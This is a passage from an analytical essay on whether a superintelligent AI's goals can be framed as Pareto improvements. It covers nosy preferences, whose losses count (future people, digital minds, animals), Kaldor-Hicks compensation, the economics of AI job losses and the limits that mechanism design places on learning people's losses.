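Dworkin, a legal philosopher, distinguished personal from external preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of something, and an external preference is for other people to have it or go without. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, counting their votes gives the swimmers extra weight, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting. His argument doesn't apply directly to a Pareto test, which doesn't count votes. But external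 preferences do more damage under a Pareto test, because they don't just add weight to one side but let people veto changes to each other's lives.

Under this rule, Prude's objection to Lewd's reading doesn't count, so Lewd reads the book. Bob's wish to see heretics punished doesn't count either, but neither do generous preferences. If an AI finds a crueller and cheaper way to raise chickens, and the chickens don't count, the only objections would come from people who care about chickens, and the rule ignores those objections. Many decent people would reject such a rule.

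Harsanyi, whose theorem produced the weighted sums earlier, would exclude only antisocial preferences. This would keep the preferences of the friends of chickens and remove the cake fanatic's spite, and more people could probably accept it. But it requires the AI to judge motives, and Bob thinks he is defending justice, not being malicious. The commenter suggested a similar filter, which would count a preference that Dave stop cracking his knuckles but not a preference that he suffer. Cederborg answered with the example of George, who feels no hatred and doesn't mention suffering, but would find it rather nice if heretics received a particular treatment. Dave would find that treatment unbearable.

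In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes filtering the preferences that go into a decision from limiting its outcomes, for example through constitutional rights. He observes that people already filter some of their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. A limit on outcomes would forbid the treatment George wants for Dave without anyone having to examine George's motives. But it would only prevent the AI from harming Dave. If George would count Dave's escape as a loss, the Pareto test would still let him veto everything else.

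Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes an operation on people's utility functions that she calls "denosing", because it removes nosiness. Let xᵢ be person i's experiences, x₋ᵢ everyone else's, and y the facts that nobody can observe directly. The operator replaces uᵢ with

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the others.

The AI judges how good an outcome is for person i as if everyone else's experiences were just as person i would like. It then works out a bargain using these altered preferences, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses people's original preferences.

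The book example shows why there are two rounds. The operator assumes that people's experiences can vary independently, so suppose there are two copies. Lewd gains 1 from reading and 2 if Prude reads. Prude loses 1 by reading and 2 if Lewd reads. With the nosiness removed, Lewd wants to read and Prude doesn't, so the fallback is that only Lewd reads. By their original preferences, this is worth 1 to Lewd and −2 to Prude. If only Prude reads, Lewd gets 2 and Prude gets −1, so both prefer that and the second bargain selects it. This is much like Gibbard's contract. Nosy preferences can therefore produce exchanges that benefit both sides, but they can't reduce what someone starts with.

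The first round proceeds as if Dave were being punished, so Bob has nothing to complain about. If Bob's objection concerns an unobservable fact, such as whether the AI is truly ethical, the operator does not remove it. Kosoy suggests also removing the dependence on y for such outliers. Another critic raised the harder case of a person who wants an experience that contains a detailed simulation of somebody else suffering. The simulation is formally part of that person's own experience, so the operator does not remove the preference for it. Kosoy hopes that a more developed theory would exclude this case. The proposal also changes the standard, because an outcome better than everyone dying need not be better than a world without superintelligence.

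Cederborg would give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else would like the AI to alter him so that he no longer wants to. An AI that does what the group wants will alter him, but one with Cederborg's feature will leave him alone. In one suggested version, a preference about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it.

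Most people would probably want this protection themselves, which counts in its favour. But the first half of the condition is risky, because an inquisitor who thinks torture will save Steve's soul is concerned for Steve's well-being and so wouldn't need Steve's approval. It is also unclear which preferences are "about" a person, a weakness that Dworkin's rule shares. A man who can't sleep because his neighbour plays the drums has a preference about both his own bedroom and what his neighbour does at night. Prude could say that he simply wants to live in a town without indecent books.

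Cederborg calls the feature necessary but not sufficient for safety, and gives a case that defeats nearly all of these filters. Long ago, Egyptians pulled down a temple and used its stones to build another, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the first temple must do so. Ahmose believes the same about the second, which needs the same stones. If no powerful AI acts, some later disaster will destroy the stones, and both men would prefer that to an AI deliberately building the wrong temple. Neither man hates anyone or wants anything from another person, and an AI could easily meet either demand if it were the only one. But whatever the AI does with the stones, at least one of them ranks the result below the baseline.

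An AI could override both men by counting only how well each person's own life goes. This standard is coherent, and most people would probably welcome it for the stones, though they might be less happy to have it applied to things they hold sacred themselves. Bob would reject it, along with every other repair here, so the first premise of the case for a Pareto requirement would have to change from "everyone can accept" to something like "everyone who respects other people's lives can accept".

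Cederborg observes that economists already make an exclusion of this kind without noticing. An economist who calls a tax reform a Pareto improvement isn't thinking about people who would hate to see heretics better off. Forgetting them does no harm because they can't veto tax policy. But they could veto an AI's actions under a Pareto requirement, unless the designers wrote the exclusion into the rule.

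## Who is included in "everyone"

Designers who cannot satisfy Bob could leave him off the list of those whose losses count. If people like Bob were the only obstacle, the AI could then find Pareto improvements again, but it would also be free to do anything to Bob.

In the cake example, the AI could not torture anyone while the nine heretics and the fanatic were all on the list. If only the fanatic is on it, torturing the heretics is a Pareto improvement, because he enjoys it and nobody on the list is made worse off. The torture also uses up no cake. Cederborg thinks that if designers shrink the group until Pareto improvements exist, many of those left out would find the result worse than extinction.

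A longer list protects more parties, but each new member can block changes that suit everyone else. Under an exact Pareto requirement, a party either has a veto or doesn't count. Ordinary moral thinking leaves a lot of room between these extremes, so a horse, or a stranger born in 2300, can count for something without being able to stop a hospital from being built.

Proposals differ on who counts as "everyone". davidad's wording covers "all citizens", which, taken literally, leaves out stateless people. Bostrom and colleagues extend their principle of universal benefit to anyone else the transition could harm, but they treat digital minds and population growth as separate policy questions.

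### People not yet born

Most people who will ever be affected by a powerful AI may not have been conceived yet, and designers can't simply add them to the list. If your parents had conceived a child a moment later, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg, and the child would have been someone else. An AI that changes where people work or when they go to bed therefore changes who is born, starting about nine months after its deployment. Within a century or so, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. (If the AI cured ageing, people alive today would keep their protection indefinitely, while those born later had none.)

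Part Four of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out the non-identity problem. People who would not have existed without a policy can't say that it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, at least if their lives are worth living.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts Parfit's case of a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. The table adds an AI and a baseline to this case. A value below zero means a life not worth living.

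| | Maya and Tom, alive now | People alive in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no superintelligence | 30 each | Ada and Ben, 60 each |
| Conservation | 48 each | Carla and Cyrus, 90 each |
| Depletion | 50 each | Dora and Dev, 20 each |

If we compare only people who exist in both outcomes, both policies are Pareto improvements on the baseline, because Maya and Tom gain and nobody else exists in more than one outcome. But Depletion is also a Pareto improvement on Conservation, since Maya and Tom gain two units each, and Carla and Cyrus don't count because neither exists in both outcomes. The AI may choose either policy under the filter reading, but under the goal reading, an AI told to continue until no improvement remains must switch from Conservation to Depletion.

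Dora and Dev at least have lives worth living. If Depletion left them at −20, the philosopher David Heyd would still deny that it made them worse off, because he thinks we cannot meaningfully compare a life with never having existed. A Pareto requirement built on his view would allow an AI to create people whose whole lives were agony.

Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that choices like Depletion wrong nobody when the resulting lives are worth living. Parfit found the argument worrying. In a passage quoted in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, he asks whether we should pretend that depletion is against the interests of future people, and admits he is tempted to suppress the argument. Someone who has to write down uᵢ for an AI can't avoid the argument in these ways, because they must decide what to enter for Dora in the first row.

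### Filling in the missing baselines

Economists who study fertility have the same difficulty. In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) ask whether two people with one unit each are better or worse off than one person with two. They observe that the usual Pareto test can't settle this, and propose two replacements.

The first, A-efficiency, compares only the people who are alive in both outcomes, as the verdicts on Depletion did. Golosov and colleagues warn that such comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose that three people might be born, but only two of them under any one plan:

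- Plan 1 gives Ines 1 and Kofi 2.
- Plan 2 gives Ines 2 and Jun 1.
- Plan 3 gives Jun 2 and Kofi 1.

Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 is better for Ines, the only person in both. Moving from plan 2 to plan 3 is better for Jun, and moving from plan 3 back to plan 1 is better for Kofi. The first two moves together take Kofi from 2 to 1, which couldn't happen with a fixed population. It happens here because plan 2 doesn't include him, so neither move counts his loss.

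The second, P-efficiency, also assigns a welfare level to people who are never born. Golosov and colleagues take no position on what that level should be, and say that nobody could observe the preferences it is meant to represent. They point out that if life is always better than non-existence, a population can never be too large, because any smaller one deprives somebody of a life.

Used as a Pareto filter, this would block almost every change. If non-existence counts as zero, Ada and Ben each lose 60 units under Conservation because they are never born. A cure for malaria fails for the same reason. Raising the level to 70 lets Conservation pass, but it implies that Ada and Ben, whose lives are good, would have been better off not existing. In general, a change passes only if everyone it adds to the population is at least as well off as everyone it removes. With billions of people added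 and removed, this will practically never happen.

Another fix is to compare positions instead of particular people. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that a choice can be worse for "the child" of a couple even if the couple would otherwise have had a different child. In the same way, "the people alive in 200 years" have 60 each in the baseline and 20 under Depletion, so Depletion fails and Conservation passes. This seems the right result, and the approach doesn't require a welfare level for non-existence. Parfit doubted that it explains what is wrong with such choices, since the policy has done nothing bad to Dora, but an AI could perhaps follow a good rule without that explanation.

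The larger problem is choosing the positions. Suppose Ada lives in the north and has 80 units, while Ben lives in the south and has 40. Under some policy, a different northerner has 40 and a different southerner has 80. The northerner is 40 units worse off if we match people by region, but nobody is worse off if we match them by rank, comparing the best-off with the best-off. If the policy also results in a third person existing, we have nobody to compare that person with. Mahtani's objection to the ex ante test, that the verdict depends on how we describe people, applies here too.

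Designers could instead leave future people out of the Pareto test and give the AI a separate duty to them. One version, based on accounts of harm described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would forbid the AI from bringing about lives below some decent minimum. A minimum of 40 rules out Depletion but still allows a policy that leaves future people at 41 instead of 90 so that Maya and Tom can gain a little more. The duty can also conflict with the Pareto requirement. If the only way to keep future people above 40 left Maya at 29, somebody would have to weigh her loss against their gain.

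Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, proposed a duty that is sensitive to larger differences. One outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Existing can itself be a benefit, so Carla and Cyrus receive 90 each from Conservation, while Dora and Dev receive 20 each from Depletion. Conservation is better in both ways. But if Depletion led to 200 people at 20, the total benefit to future people would be 4,000 instead of 180, so Depletion would be better in total while Conservation would still be better for each person. Parfit's principle doesn't specify how to weigh total benefit against benefit per person.

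A complete ranking of populations would settle such cases, but Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, explains why nobody has found an acceptable one. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every such ranking has at least one of six implications that most people would find very hard to accept. One is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley would rather let AI systems leave some populations unranked. He also worries that an AI that learns its goals by pooling existing people's preferences may commit us to what he calls a "dictatorship of the present".

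### Minds that people create

New kinds of minds may also appear after powerful AI, some with interests of their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. For instance, a digital mind might need much less energy than a human body, run thousands of times faster than a brain, or enjoy pleasures that don't fade with repetition. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, so if they all qualified for a basic income on the same terms as humans, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive.

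Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans, although a utilitarian might conclude that humans should hand over everything. They estimate that this split is about 99.99 per cent as good for a total utilitarian as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, and might be more than 90 per cent as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything.

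Whether humans end up with more than they have now depends on growth. With a share of 0.01 per cent, humanity would have a tenth of its present resources after Drexler's thousandfold expansion, and a hundred times its present resources after a millionfold expansion. Shulman and Bostrom have growth on the larger scale in mind, which makes the division seem very attractive. They consider it harder to keep the arrangement stable once one side vastly outnumbers the other.

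*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single being whose interests outweigh a human's (a "super-beneficiary") with many beings whose interests do so collectively. The distinction matters for utilitarians, but a Pareto test uses neither idea. A super-beneficiary included in "everyone" has one veto, like anyone else, and even a billion digital minds can't outweigh a single human if they are excluded.

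A created mind has no baseline at the moment of its creation, because it doesn't exist in the present or in the future without superintelligence. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the couple would otherwise have had a different child or none, so by a Pareto test no one is worse off. A company that created minds in order to keep everything they earned could use the same defence. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) discuss a milder economic case, in which transferring property rights from children to parents leads to more births and looks like a Pareto improvement, although the ordinary concept of a Pareto improvement is not well defined in that case.

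What happens to minds after they are created depends on when the baseline is set. If designers fix it before the transition, minds created later never acquire one, and the AI is allowed to erase them whenever newer models are more productive. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to such erasure. If the baseline is instead the moment before each action, a mind has a baseline, and therefore a veto, as soon as it exists, so anyone who can build minds can create vetoes. A company could block any reform that would close its data centre by filling it with minds that would be worse off if it closed.

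Democracies would have a similar problem if people could make copies of themselves that vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who creates new voters might have to divide their own vote among them. A veto can't be divided this way, because one objector can block a proposal just as effectively as a million can.

Designers could instead create only minds that are content with a human-friendly arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be permissible, partly because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences and has no obvious default. In an extreme case, a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist would hardly ever object to anything, so its consent would be very little evidence that the arrangement is fair.

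It is also unclear how many minds there are. If an AI deletes one of two exact copies of a mind, someone has lost everything if the copies count as two people, but nobody has lost anything if they count as one. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, deliberately makes no assumption about how to tell one digital mind from another.

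### Animals

According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), people once treated mainly mammals as possibly sentient, but now also include cephalopods, such as octopuses, and arthropods, such as crabs and insects. They do this mainly as a precaution, in case these animals are sentient. This is sensible if inclusion means some protection from cruelty, but it has much greater drawbacks if inclusion means a veto. An AI could then not clear a field for a hospital, because that would crush beetles, or save a rabbit from a fox, because the fox would lose a meal.

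Without exceptions, then, the rule would forbid nearly everything. It could also protect farm animals very little. If the baseline is the present, a hen in a cage only has to stay as well off as she is now. We might ask how she would have fared if humans had left her alone, but humans bred her, so she wouldn't have existed. An entitlement baseline could give her a better life, but someone would first have to decide what hens are entitled to. The non-identity problem also arises almost at once, because chickens bred for meat usually live only a few weeks, and an AI that designs a crueller farm for next year's birds makes no chicken worse off than it would have been.

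Animals may benefit because some people care about them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a little about animals but mostly about consumers who want cheap meat. The planner permits factory farming in a poor economy, but in a rich enough one even slight concern for animals is enough to end it, and meat substitutes might remove the conflict. Bostrom and colleagues think the same wealth could pay for help to wild animals. All of this depends on the planner caring at least a little about animals.

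### Whose volition counts

Arbital similarly relies on human concern when it explains whose wishes should go into coherent extrapolated volition. It includes all existing humans and nobody else. If people would want to protect animals after learning more and thinking longer, the AI will protect them anyway. If the designers included animals directly, they might regret it, since nobody knows what a mammal would want after such reflection. The most alarming possibility Arbital raises is that the animals would choose to become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.

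The dead are harder to exclude on these grounds, because their values resemble ours and some of them contributed to the science. Arbital's reasons for excluding them are political. "Everyone now alive" is a simple line that people could agree on without a fight, and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object to it. But Arbital includes young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom doctors could revive, although they can't object either. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be worse behaviour than ignoring the dead, and that these people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

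That last reason seems the strongest, but it also applies to future people and created minds. A commenter on the page doubts that the line is as natural as Arbital claims. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, an old-fashioned one might include every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter also points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

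Arbital tests its own answer with a hard case in which 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The proposed safeguard is to approve or reject the result according to the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would lead to action with no concern for others. If that result is rejected in the same way, the AI shuts down.

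A Pareto requirement might protect the artificial people better, even if "everyone" included only existing humans. A single person could veto a superintelligence that allowed such cruelty if they would rather have no superintelligence at all. But this works only if the AI counts preferences about how others fare, and if it counts all such preferences, Bob regains his veto.

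## Losers, compensation and "almost everyone"

Neither Drexler nor davidad asks for a world with no losers, so one objector like Bob wouldn't rule out either one's goal. But *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says "(almost) everyone" and *A list of core AI safety problems* says "as close as possible", and neither specifies how to measure closeness, so it's unclear whether a plan that ruins one person is closer to a Pareto improvement than a plan that slightly annoys thousands.

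### Three routes for a railway

An AI is planning a railway for a region of 10,000 people. All three possible routes bring the same benefits, but different people lose.

| Route | Who loses | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a farm | 1 farmer, who loses her livelihood | 100 | 100 |
| Through a hamlet | 10 residents, who have to move | 6 | 60 |
| Past a town | 2,000 residents, who hear the trains | 0.1 | 200 |

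The farm route has the fewest losers, the town route has the smallest loss for any one person, and the hamlet route has the smallest total. A single formula covers all three ways of measuring. Let ℓᵢ be person i's loss, and let the distance from a Pareto improvement be

D = sum of ℓᵢᵖ over everyone who loses.

When p is close to zero, D is roughly the number of losers. When p is 1, D is the total loss, and when p is very large, D depends almost entirely on the largest single loss. The farm route comes closest to a Pareto improvement if p is below about 0.82, the hamlet route if p is between 0.82 and 1.29, and the town route if p is higher.

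The farmer loses a thousand times as much as each resident of the town. If p is 1, ruining her is as bad as disturbing a thousand residents, and if p is 2, it is as bad as disturbing a million. Anyone who writes "as close as possible" into an AI's instructions has to choose how to weigh the number of losers against the size of their losses. Weighing them this way is aggregation, because small losses to many people can then outweigh a large loss to one.

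Designers could set a fixed limit instead of measuring distance. A limit on total loss still requires a common unit for adding up different people's losses. A limit on the share of people who lose doesn't require one, but it ignores how much they lose. If the limit were 1 per cent of the world's population, an AI could take everything from about 80 million people.

A cap on each person's loss stays closest to the original idea. "Nobody may fall more than 5 units below the baseline" is the exact requirement with a baseline 5 units lower. It involves no aggregation, and if designers express the cap in each person's own terms, such as 2 per cent of their income, the AI doesn't have to compare people either. But a cap alone allows pointless harm, since the AI could take 4.9 units from each of 9,999 people in the region and give one unit to the remaining person. To rule that out, the AI has to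 judge whether the gains are large enough to justify the losses, which requires aggregation.

Small tolerated losses also add up. If each of a hundred projects takes 1 per cent of what someone has left, that person ends up with about 37 per cent of what they started with. If each project instead harms a random 1 per cent of people, about 63 per cent of the population will lose at least once. The same people may also lose every time, perhaps because they live where land is cheap. An AI could prevent this by measuring every project's losses from the original baseline, but it would then use up its tolerance quickly.

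Drexler can leave "almost" vague because he is describing a coalition, which only needs enough members to succeed, but an AI that has to choose a route must define the word more precisely.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists met the same difficulty in the 1930s. When Britain repealed its tariffs on grain in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landlords stood to lose, so an economist who refused to compare the two groups couldn't call repeal an improvement. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. If they could, the change is a potential Pareto improvement. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question. John Hicks supported the approach, and his name became attached to the reverse test of whether the losers could bribe the winners to give up the change.

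The test makes it much easier to approve the railway. If the route across the farm is worth $10 million to everyone else and the farmer would accept $1 million, the route passes even if nobody pays her. The test requires only that the gains be large enough to compensate her, so a route that passes can still leave her worse off.

It can also approve a change and then approve its reversal, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose an AI can run a factory in two ways:

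- Under plan 1, Maya gets 20 loaves of bread and Tom gets 10 cheeses.
- Under plan 2, Maya gets 10 loaves and Tom gets 20 cheeses.

Maya and Tom each value a loaf or a cheese at 1, and each loaf paired with a cheese adds 1 more. Plan 1 is therefore worth 20 to Maya and 10 to Tom, and plan 2 is worth 10 to Maya and 20 to Tom.

If the AI switches from plan 1 to plan 2, Tom could give Maya 8 of his cheeses. She would then have 10 loaves and 8 cheeses, worth 26 to her, and he would have goods worth 12 to him. Both would be better off than under plan 1, so the switch passes Kaldor's test. But if the AI switches back, Maya could give Tom 8 loaves, which would leave him with goods worth 26 to him and her with goods worth 12 to her. Both would then be better off than under plan 2, so switching back also passes. An AI using this test could switch back and forth forever without Tom or Maya ever compensating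 the other.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails it. Under this double test, the AI can't rank the two plans, and longer chains of comparisons can still be inconsistent. Actually compensating the losers works better, because if Tom hands over the cheeses, the switch is a real Pareto improvement and the cycle can't arise.

People who apply the test usually measure gains and losses in money, which favours richer people. Suppose a data centre's cooling fans disturb everyone who lives near them equally, by as much as losing 5 per cent of their income. A household with $1 million a year would pay $50,000 to be rid of the noise. A household with $20,000 a year would accept about $1,050 to put up with it. Moving the fans from beside one rich household to beside forty poor ones is then a potential Pareto improvement, because the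 forty would accept about $42,000 in total. If the rich household pays them, the move may be a good deal for everyone. If it doesn't, the forty households get the noise without compensation, and the move passes the test only because they are poor.

### When the winners can afford to pay

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) argues that whether the winners from AI can compensate the losers depends on how costly redistribution is and how well markets work.

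If redistribution costs nothing and markets work well, technical progress can always make everyone better off, because it increases total output and the government can transfer the extra to whoever lost. But the government may not do this, and Korinek and Stiglitz think that workers who expect no compensation are rational to resist technical progress. They observe that in a perfect market the question of compensation would never arise, because workers would have insured themselves against AI. To get a cheap policy, though, workers would have needed to buy it before anyone had thought of AI.

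Redistribution has a cost because people avoid taxes or work less. Suppose AI raises the income of its owners by 50 and lowers that of workers by 30. If a third of the money raised is lost, the owners must pay 45 to deliver 30, which leaves them 5 ahead. If half is lost, they must pay 60, which is more than they gained, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the costs are usually this high. They say Bill Gates would hardly have worked less if the government had promised to take half of his returns above $10 billion.

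When markets work badly, even costless redistribution may not be enough to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming around the start of the twentieth century. Better methods lowered crop prices and ruined many farmers, who couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities. These farmers also stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers lost as well. On one interpretation of the Great Depression, the new methods left less in total to redistribute. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this necessarily describes AI, but it shows that higher productivity alone doesn't guarantee that the winners can compensate the losers.

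They are more optimistic about the long run. If machines can do all human work and people can build as many machines as they like, the gains go to whatever remains scarce, such as land. Governments can tax land without reducing the amount of it, so compensation becomes easy to finance.

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate how high the tax would have to be in the meantime. In their model, some workers compete directly with AI and others build it. As AI becomes more productive, wages fall for the workers it replaces and rise faster than the economy grows for those who build it. The table shows a simple case with equal numbers of each, in which everyone earns 50 at the start and replaced workers can't get jobs building AI.

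| Productivity of AI compared with the start | Replaced workers earn | Builders earn | Tax on builders that keeps replaced workers at 50 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times | 25 | 100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 100 times | 5 | 500 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax rate needed for bare compensation rises at first and then falls, because the builders' income keeps growing while the replaced workers' losses are limited to what they had. Compensation is therefore hardest early on, when many people have already lost and the winners are not yet very rich. The tax rate needed for equal sharing rises throughout.

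These results are encouraging, but the model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so no money is lost in redistribution. It also tracks groups of workers, and a group can be fully compensated on average while many of its members are not. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that strict Pareto improvements are very difficult to find when every individual is considered. An entrepreneur driven out of business by a better product loses even if entrepreneurs as a group do well. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend analysing broad groups and leaving individual losers to a social safety net. That is reasonable for economic policy, but it abandons the condition that no one is made worse off, which made the Pareto requirement attractive.

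### What happened to the losers from Chinese imports

Trade with China is probably the best-studied recent case of a change that benefited a country overall but hurt some of its people. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Areas that had specialised in goods China began to export, such as furniture, faced much more competition than others. American demand could also have driven the growth in imports, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part caused by changes in China.

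In the more exposed areas, unemployment rose, wages fell and more people stopped looking for work. For every $1,000 of additional imports per worker, household wage income fell by about $549 a year for each working-age adult, and government payments rose by about $58 per person. Most of the increase in payments came through general programmes such as disability, retirement and medical benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost their jobs to trade, accounted for less than 1 per cent of it.

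The comparison between areas leaves out what everyone gained from cheaper goods. But *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that incomes per person in the exposed areas were still lower in 2019, nine years after the surge in imports levelled off. Even on generous estimates of the benefits to consumers, a substantial fraction of local areas seem to have lost real income.

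*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study using individual records, found that after 2010 the exposed areas more than replaced the manufacturing jobs they had lost. But the new jobs went mostly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first job in the country, and few former factory workers moved into them. Those workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. An AI that checked only whether each area had recovered would have missed these workers' losses.

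None of this proves that compensation for AI would fail too. The losses from trade were concentrated in particular towns, while AI may affect well-connected professionals in large cities, who are harder for politicians to ignore. Still, the United States had the money to compensate its displaced factory workers and mostly didn't, so being able to pay for compensation doesn't guarantee that people will receive it.

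### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Several proposals from 2026 would make the winners pay in advance. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office says the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

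The obvious losers are the shareholders, who would lose half of their holdings. They might not be worse off than before AI, since someone whose shares had risen tenfold would still have five times the original value. A less obvious loser is an American translator whose income has fallen by $40,000 and who receives $1,000. A translator in Budapest who lost the same work to the same system would receive nothing.

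Other proposals would have similar gaps. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would pay its returns to citizens, though the company describes its ideas as only a starting point. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would finance a universal basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. A basic income would fully compensate people who had earned less than it pays, but only partly compensate people who had earned more.

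The Trump administration has also considered taking public stakes in AI companies, but the idea had no legal mechanism when Stan (2026) reported on it in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that income from the government's existing shareholdings is not earmarked for any specific purpose, and that no current rule would direct such money to people AI had harmed.

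Equal payments are easy to administer because nobody has to prove a loss, but they are a very expensive way to compensate people who lose a lot. Paying $40,000 to every American would cost about $13.6 trillion a year. The dividend from Sanders's fund, about $350 billion, could fully compensate nearly nine million people who had each lost $40,000 in income. Anthropic's policy ideas, which it sorts by severity of disruption, include fiscal support for displaced workers. Targeting money this way requires finding out who lost and how much.

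### Why losses are hard to learn

The farmer on the railway's route would accept $1 million for her land. If the railway needs her consent and is worth $10 million, she can ask for $9 million and still leave the others with a gain. If a second farmer on the route also asks for $9 million, the total is $18 million and the railway won't be built. Economists call such people holdouts. They are a problem partly because others don't know what the land is worth to them and can't tell an honest refusal from a bluff.

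Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that clever rules can't fully solve this problem. Take one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows only their own valuation, in a situation where either of them might value the object more. In general, no scheme can meet all of these conditions:

1. The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
2. Neither side does better by lying.
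3. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
4. Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

To see why, suppose that a plot of land is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000 to its owner and, independently, any amount in that range to the railway. One way to make both sides honest is to charge the railway what the owner says the land is worth and pay the owner what the railway says it is worth. Neither side can then improve its own price by lying. But each receives the entire gain from the sale, so an outsider has to contribute a sum equal to that gain, which averages about $16,700 over all possible cases. No other scheme that meets the first three conditions costs less.

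Without an outsider, the best scheme allows a sale only if the railway values the land at least $25,000 more than the owner does. The land is then sold 28 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 50 per cent, and about a sixth of the possible gains are lost, which is tolerable when only two people are involved.

The result is much worse with a large group. In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied public projects where each person has a veto and private information about what the project is worth to them. They proved that as the group grows, the chance of agreeing on the project can fall towards zero, even if it is almost certainly worthwhile.

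For example, a reform might produce $100 per person, which the group can divide as it likes. It would also cost each person either $20 or $140, with equal probability, and only that person would know which. The average loss is $80, so a large group will nearly always have enough money to compensate everybody.

With only two people, a good scheme exists. The reform goes ahead unless both claim to lose $140. If only one does, that person receives $140 and the other receives $60. If neither does, they get $100 each. Someone who really loses $20 has no reason to lie. They gain $60 on average by telling the truth, and they would also gain $60 on average by claiming $140, because the lie would gain them $120 half the time and stop the reform the other half.

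In a crowd, one person's lie hardly ever kills the reform. To see how much this matters, let q be the chance that the reform goes ahead when a particular person reports the small loss, and r the chance when they report the large one. People with the large loss must receive at least 140r on average, or they would use their veto. People with the small loss could gain 120r by pretending to have the large one, so the scheme must pay them at least 20q + 120r to keep them honest. The average payment can't exceed the money available, which gives

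½(20q + 120r) + ½(140r) ≤ 100 × ½(q + r), and therefore r ≤ q/2.

Each person's report of a large loss must therefore at least halve the chance that the reform is adopted. Hardly anyone in a large group can have that much influence unless the scheme almost always rejects the reform.

| People in the group | How often the reform is worthwhile | How often the best scheme can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
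| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

A Pareto requirement that lets everyone on Earth report their own losses would have the same problem as the last row, only far worse. These people are all willing to accept money, unlike Bob, whom no payment would satisfy.

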